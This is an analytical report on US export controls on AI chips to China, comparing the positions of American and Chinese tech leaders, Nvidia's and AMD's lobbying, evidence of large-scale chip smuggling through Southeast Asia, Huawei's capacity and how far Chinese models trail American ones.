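Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has given the fullest argument against limiting sales to friendly countries. When the diffusion rule came out in January 2025, he said Microsoft was confident it could comply. By late February he was urging the Trump administration to change it. He objected to putting countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India in the middle tier, arguing that customers there could no longer count on getting all the American computing power they wanted and might turn to Chinese suppliers. He wanted to drop the numerical caps and keep the security standards for data centres.

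At the May 2025 Senate hearing, he said the most important factor in the race was whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Executives from OpenAI and AMD joined him in asking Washington to champion exports of AI chips, as reported in The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*.

Smith's argument depends on buyers having a Chinese supplier to turn to. Chinese factories cannot yet meet demand at home, so a Polish company that was refused Nvidia chips in 2025 would have struggled to get comparable ones from Huawei in any quantity. The risk grows as Chinese output grows, and buyers who build around one company's chips and software are slow to switch. The risk also applies to models, because buyers can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips.

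Microsoft has supported restrictions on China itself. In November 2025 it backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence bill, although BIS later included a similar condition in the H200 rule. Both of Microsoft's positions fit its business. It buys enormous numbers of chips and benefits from getting them before Chinese buyers do. It is also building data centres abroad, including in the UAE, where it plans to spend about $15 billion between 2023 and 2029. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

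Of these leaders, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said most clearly that the controls have an effect. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they were "clearly working in a way". He pointed to DeepSeek's admired low-level engineering, which he said its staff had to do only because Nvidia could sell them nothing better than weakened chips. American labs had spent that time on other things. This shows that the controls took up DeepSeek's engineering time, though the methods it developed would also save compute on better chips. A manifesto he published in July 2026 was about giving everyone access to powerful AI so that a few companies and governments do not control it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He does not appear to have said whether Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China.

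Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, was running the data-labelling company Scale AI when he told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not talk about because of the export controls. He said the controls would still limit DeepSeek in future. Wang gave no evidence that DeepSeek had that many H100s, and his claim implies far more smuggling than the mix of H100s and weaker chips that Amodei described a few days later. Wang seems to have made no clear statement about chip sales since joining Meta.

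Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted on a podcast in January 2026 that China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute, because it is adding electricity so quickly and will "figure out the chips". Power is an advantage for China, as Anthropic's Chhabra told the Senate, but AI compute also requires chips, and Musk did not explain how soon Chinese factories would supply them. He has taken no clear position on selling chips to China or limiting sales elsewhere. He has interests on several sides: xAI competes with Chinese labs, Nvidia has invested in it, it has planned a large data centre in Saudi Arabia, and Musk's car company, Tesla, has a factory in Shanghai.

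### What Chinese lab leaders say about the shortage

The best-known statement is from Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money (translated by ChinaTalk). Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, argued after R1 came out that revoking the controls would be a "huge victory" for China and DeepSeek (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

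The fourfold figure that Anthropic quoted from Liang is weaker evidence about the controls than it looks. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about twice as much compute because their model designs and training methods were less advanced, and that this doubled again because they learned less from the same data. Both are problems of efficiency rather than chip supply, though they make a chip shortage more damaging. The estimate also predates the more efficient DeepSeek-V3.

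Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of what his team had. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20 percent or less. If a lab is using its best hardware to serve customers, any chip that takes over that work frees the hardware for training. That would include the H20 and H200, which the administration's supporters sometimes defend as chips for running models.

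At the same conference, Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, warned that the gap with the US might be widening. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week, so he had little reason to understate his own industry's progress. But his warning looks less convincing after Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook most American models in July.

Others have sounded more relaxed. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Investors were worried about the H20 ban, so he had a strong incentive to reassure them. Tencent may also have been in an unusually good position, since a large company that bought early can rely on its stockpile for longer than a start-up can. These leaders most consistently say that the controls make it harder to do research and serve customers at the same time, and none of them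 says the controls have stopped their work completely.

### How the positions compare

| Leader or company | Sell advanced chips to China? | Limit sales to other countries? | Can controls work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and OpenAI | OpenAI supports restrictions, but pressed less for them in 2026 until November | Some limits, with wide adoption of US technology as the goal | Altman doubts it |
| Hassabis | No clear statement | No clear statement | Thinks research culture matters more |
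| Google | No clear statement | Wants lighter burdens on cloud companies | Wants a better-funded BIS |
| Smith and Microsoft | Microsoft backed priority for US buyers | Against caps, for security standards | No clear statement |
| Zuckerberg | No clear statement | No clear statement | Yes, to a degree |
| Wang | No clear statement | No clear statement | Expected them to limit DeepSeek |
| Musk | No clear statement | No clear statement | Expects China to solve its chip problem |
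| Liang | Says the embargo is DeepSeek's main problem | No clear statement | Describes a real constraint |

The American companies are less divided than they look in the table. None of them appears to have called publicly for more sales of advanced chips to China, and their firmest objections have been to limits on sales to other countries. Those limits still matter for China, because Chinese companies can rent or smuggle chips that are in third countries. A policy that keeps chips from China but allows free sales to Malaysia needs some other way to control who uses them there.

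BIS's November 2026 rule suits companies in that position because it exempts American-owned data centres from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. OpenAI and Microsoft can therefore support pressure on China with little harm to their own data centre construction abroad, as long as they do not rent much of that capacity to Chinese customers.

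## How do Nvidia and AMD answer, and whose claims have events supported?

Unlike the heads of the American AI labs, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang openly asks for more sales of advanced chips to China. AMD wants to sell there too, but says less about it. Their case rests on predictions about what China will do without American chips, and enough has happened since 2025 to check some of those predictions.

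### Huang's case for selling

Huang assumes that Chinese developers will buy AI chips from somebody. He argues that if American companies can't sell to them, the money goes to Huawei, which gets a large market without its strongest competitor. Huawei can then develop better chips and later sell them abroad. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang compared this to mobile networks, where Huawei became the biggest supplier. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

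Software makes this argument stronger. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large project to another company's chips takes months of engineering, so a Chinese lab that builds on CUDA is tied to an American supplier. A lab that has to use Huawei's chips helps find and fix faults in Huawei's software, which makes the switch easier for the next lab. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, supported Huawei's chips from the first day. Because Chinese labs give many of their models away, users in other countries could end up with models tuned for Huawei hardware.

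Huang also argues that the controls cost American companies revenue that would pay for research. In May 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry". That October, he said at an investor event in New York, "We went from 95% market share to 0%," and added that he couldn't imagine a policymaker thinking this was a good idea.

His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more cautious. He wrote that the US does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. At the 3 December hearing, he said American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government permits it, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).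 Senator Katie Britt called that "totally unacceptable".

Two days earlier Huang had gone further, saying that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The two answers are compatible, because Nvidia already has a successor to Blackwell, called Rubin, so Blackwell counts as an older generation. But allowing sales of "older generations" would eventually let China buy every chip that the US now withholds, as newer chips replace them.

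The fall from 95 percent to zero does not isolate the effect of US controls. In May 2025, Huang had put Nvidia's share at about half. By October, Washington had agreed to allow H20 sales again, but Beijing was discouraging them.

The research argument is weak for now. Nvidia's revenue rose by about two thirds, to roughly $216 billion, in the fiscal year to January 2026, even though its China business struggled for most of that year. When buyers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, sales to them replace most of the sales lost in China. The argument would be much stronger if spending on AI fell.

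### AMD and the lobbying on the defence bill

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that export rules should protect national security, but that other countries would adopt rival technology if they could not get American chips. AMD took a charge of about $800 million that year when Washington restricted its MI308, a chip made for China. It later agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip in return for licences, as Nvidia did for the H20. Su has mostly tried to work within the government's terms, and she has not argued about China's future as Huang has.

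*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies lobbied the Trump administration in 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign led by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who its sources say spoke with officials several times a day. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The 2026 lobbying looks likely to fail, because Senator Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on the day Huang testified to his committee.

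### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic said in its April 2025 defence of the diffusion rule that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Chinese customs officers had reported both kinds of smuggling, but the fake bump hid ordinary Intel processors and the lobster shipment contained ordinary graphics cards. Anthropic was right that the incidents happened, but they are little evidence of whether anyone could smuggle AI servers in bulk.

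The dispute became personal in June, when Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said. He claimed Amodei thought AI was "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. On a podcast the next month, Amodei replied that he had never said anything like that and called the claim an "outrageous lie". He has in fact argued for rules that would apply to every lab, including his own. Huang had better grounds for suspecting that Anthropic would gain from some of the policies it recommends.

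In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia-based computing capacity. Amodei still attacked the H200 sales at Davos two months later. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so it risks less by opposing Nvidia than a company that depends on a single supplier would.

Each side's argument suits its business. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and leave more chips for Anthropic to buy. Nvidia wants access to a market that Huang values at tens of billions of dollars, but earns almost nothing there from legal sales. Licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, EconoTimes reports. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes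 him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

### Is large-scale diversion possible?

Nvidia long denied that chips were being diverted. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) contrasts that remark with his later testimony. He had pointed out that a complete Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. That makes it hard to smuggle by hand, but freight companies move heavier cargo every day.

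There was good evidence against the denial even before the latest hearings. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That was far below the $10 billion that Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to hide, so the case did not settle how much smuggling there was.

The case that brought Huang before Congress concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that began buying Nvidia chips in 2023. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia says that it acted voluntarily and that the government never formally told it to stop. Bloomberg later reported that Blackwell chips had reached a Chinese data centre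 with ties to Megaspeed. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed in late November 2026.

That same month, Nvidia removed Jensen Huang as chief executive after he admitted to affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The two are not related. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for his return. He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy.

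Huang's account changed under oath. On 1 December he told the House committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Two days later he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers, and the diversion happens further down the supply chain, as PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) and Mollman and Feldman report.

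This settles whether diversion happens, but not what Nvidia knew. Huang maintains that the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee's Republican majority says Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had done. Democrats have asked why the administration, if it had suspicions, did not warn Nvidia.

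The largest estimates come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. How many chips that represents depends on their type and on how much supporting equipment the figure includes. The table assumes that the figure includes cooling and networking, and converts B200s to H100 equivalents by total processing performance.

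| If all the chips were | Assumed power per chip | Number of chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| B200s | 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.7 million |

If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips' own power, both counts roughly double. Either way, the estimate implies diversion on the scale of a million chips.

SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip supply chain, so it benefits from attention to hidden shipments, and it keeps much of its evidence for subscribers. But part of its case uses public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia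 in Taiwan's.

The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues note that the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain these shipments, since the January 2026 rule favours only exports from the United States. The firm estimates that the suspicious trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

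That $11 billion cannot account for the whole 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 per server, it buys about 27,500 servers. With eight chips each, they hold 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The rest must have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, and SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source. Much of its evidence is available only to subscribers.

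Even so, $11 billion in one year is more than Amodei thought smugglers could easily hide in total. They may have managed it partly because they only had to hide the trade from the United States. Chinese customs officials seem to have recorded much of it openly, since they did not think importing the servers broke American law. Altman's instinct that people would find workarounds has held up better than Amodei's estimate or Nvidia's denial.

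Controls may still slow the trade. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Nvidia has also developed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps identify and locate its chips, although Huang told senators that some customers and countries might refuse it. He now accepts that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is close to what Anthropic argued when it asked for more money for enforcement.

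### Is China replacing American chips?

China is replacing American chips in its legal market, but it is far from replacing them in quantity. According to the projection Anthropic cited, Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Khawam's estimate implies that all Chinese factories together would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s or H100s. If SemiAnalysis is right, the restricted chips already in China provide two to four times as much computing power as a year of Chinese production.

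These are projections, and Huawei may have done better or worse, but only a result many times better would change the comparison. In late November, The Straits Times still described Chinese suppliers as well behind Nvidia in capability.

For Huang's prediction about Huawei to come true, the company would need more than a protected market. Huawei already has more potential customers than it can serve. Its main limits are the supply of advanced memory and of factories that can make good chips in volume, and American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment hold it back there. Huawei faced no such limit when it expanded abroad in mobile networks. More H200 sales would take some revenue from Huawei but would not make its factories less productive.

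Beijing also has its own reasons for protecting Huawei. It was subsidising domestic chipmaking well before 2022, and in 2026 Chinese restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling all the H200s that Washington had licensed. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge as a result. It might therefore remain largely shut out of China even if the US dropped its controls. Huang can reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, and they surely made its drive for self-sufficiency more urgent. But an offer of more foreign chips may not change a government's mind once it has decided on that goal.

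His warning is more persuasive over ten years than over two. Software improves with use, and Chinese engineers are getting plenty of practice on Huawei's chips. If China solves its manufacturing problems in the 2030s, Huawei could enter the world market with mature software and loyal customers at home. Amodei's answer depends on powerful AI arriving before then.

### Have the controls held Chinese models back?

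The best Chinese models are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December. The gap is probably larger in some fields. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These comparisons also leave out stronger models that American labs have not released.

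Critics of the controls can reasonably say that four years of restrictions have gained very little time, but a three-month gap fits two explanations with opposite policy implications. Compute may matter less than Amodei thinks, and Chinese labs can make up for a shortage with good engineering, in which case tighter enforcement would achieve little. Or compute may matter a great deal, and Chinese labs got it through smuggling and rented data centres, so better enforcement could widen the gap.

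The evidence of diversion and Chinese lab leaders' complaints about their chip shortage make the leak explanation more plausible, but the evidence does not show which chips trained which models. A large share of the diverted chips could be running online services or sitting in data centres that no leading AI lab uses. Huang told the House committees that he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China to train models on Blackwells, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Distillation also makes the leak explanation harder to judge, because it lets a lab stay close behind with less compute than the American lab needed.

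A gap in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which matters if AI agents are to do research or hack networks in large numbers. The American lead in that capacity is much wider. If about 450,000 H100 equivalents is 4 percent of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would make around 11 million in 2026. The diverted chips, which took several years to accumulate, would equal 10 to 15 percent of that year's production. The controls have done better at limiting how much AI China can run than at keeping its best models behind.
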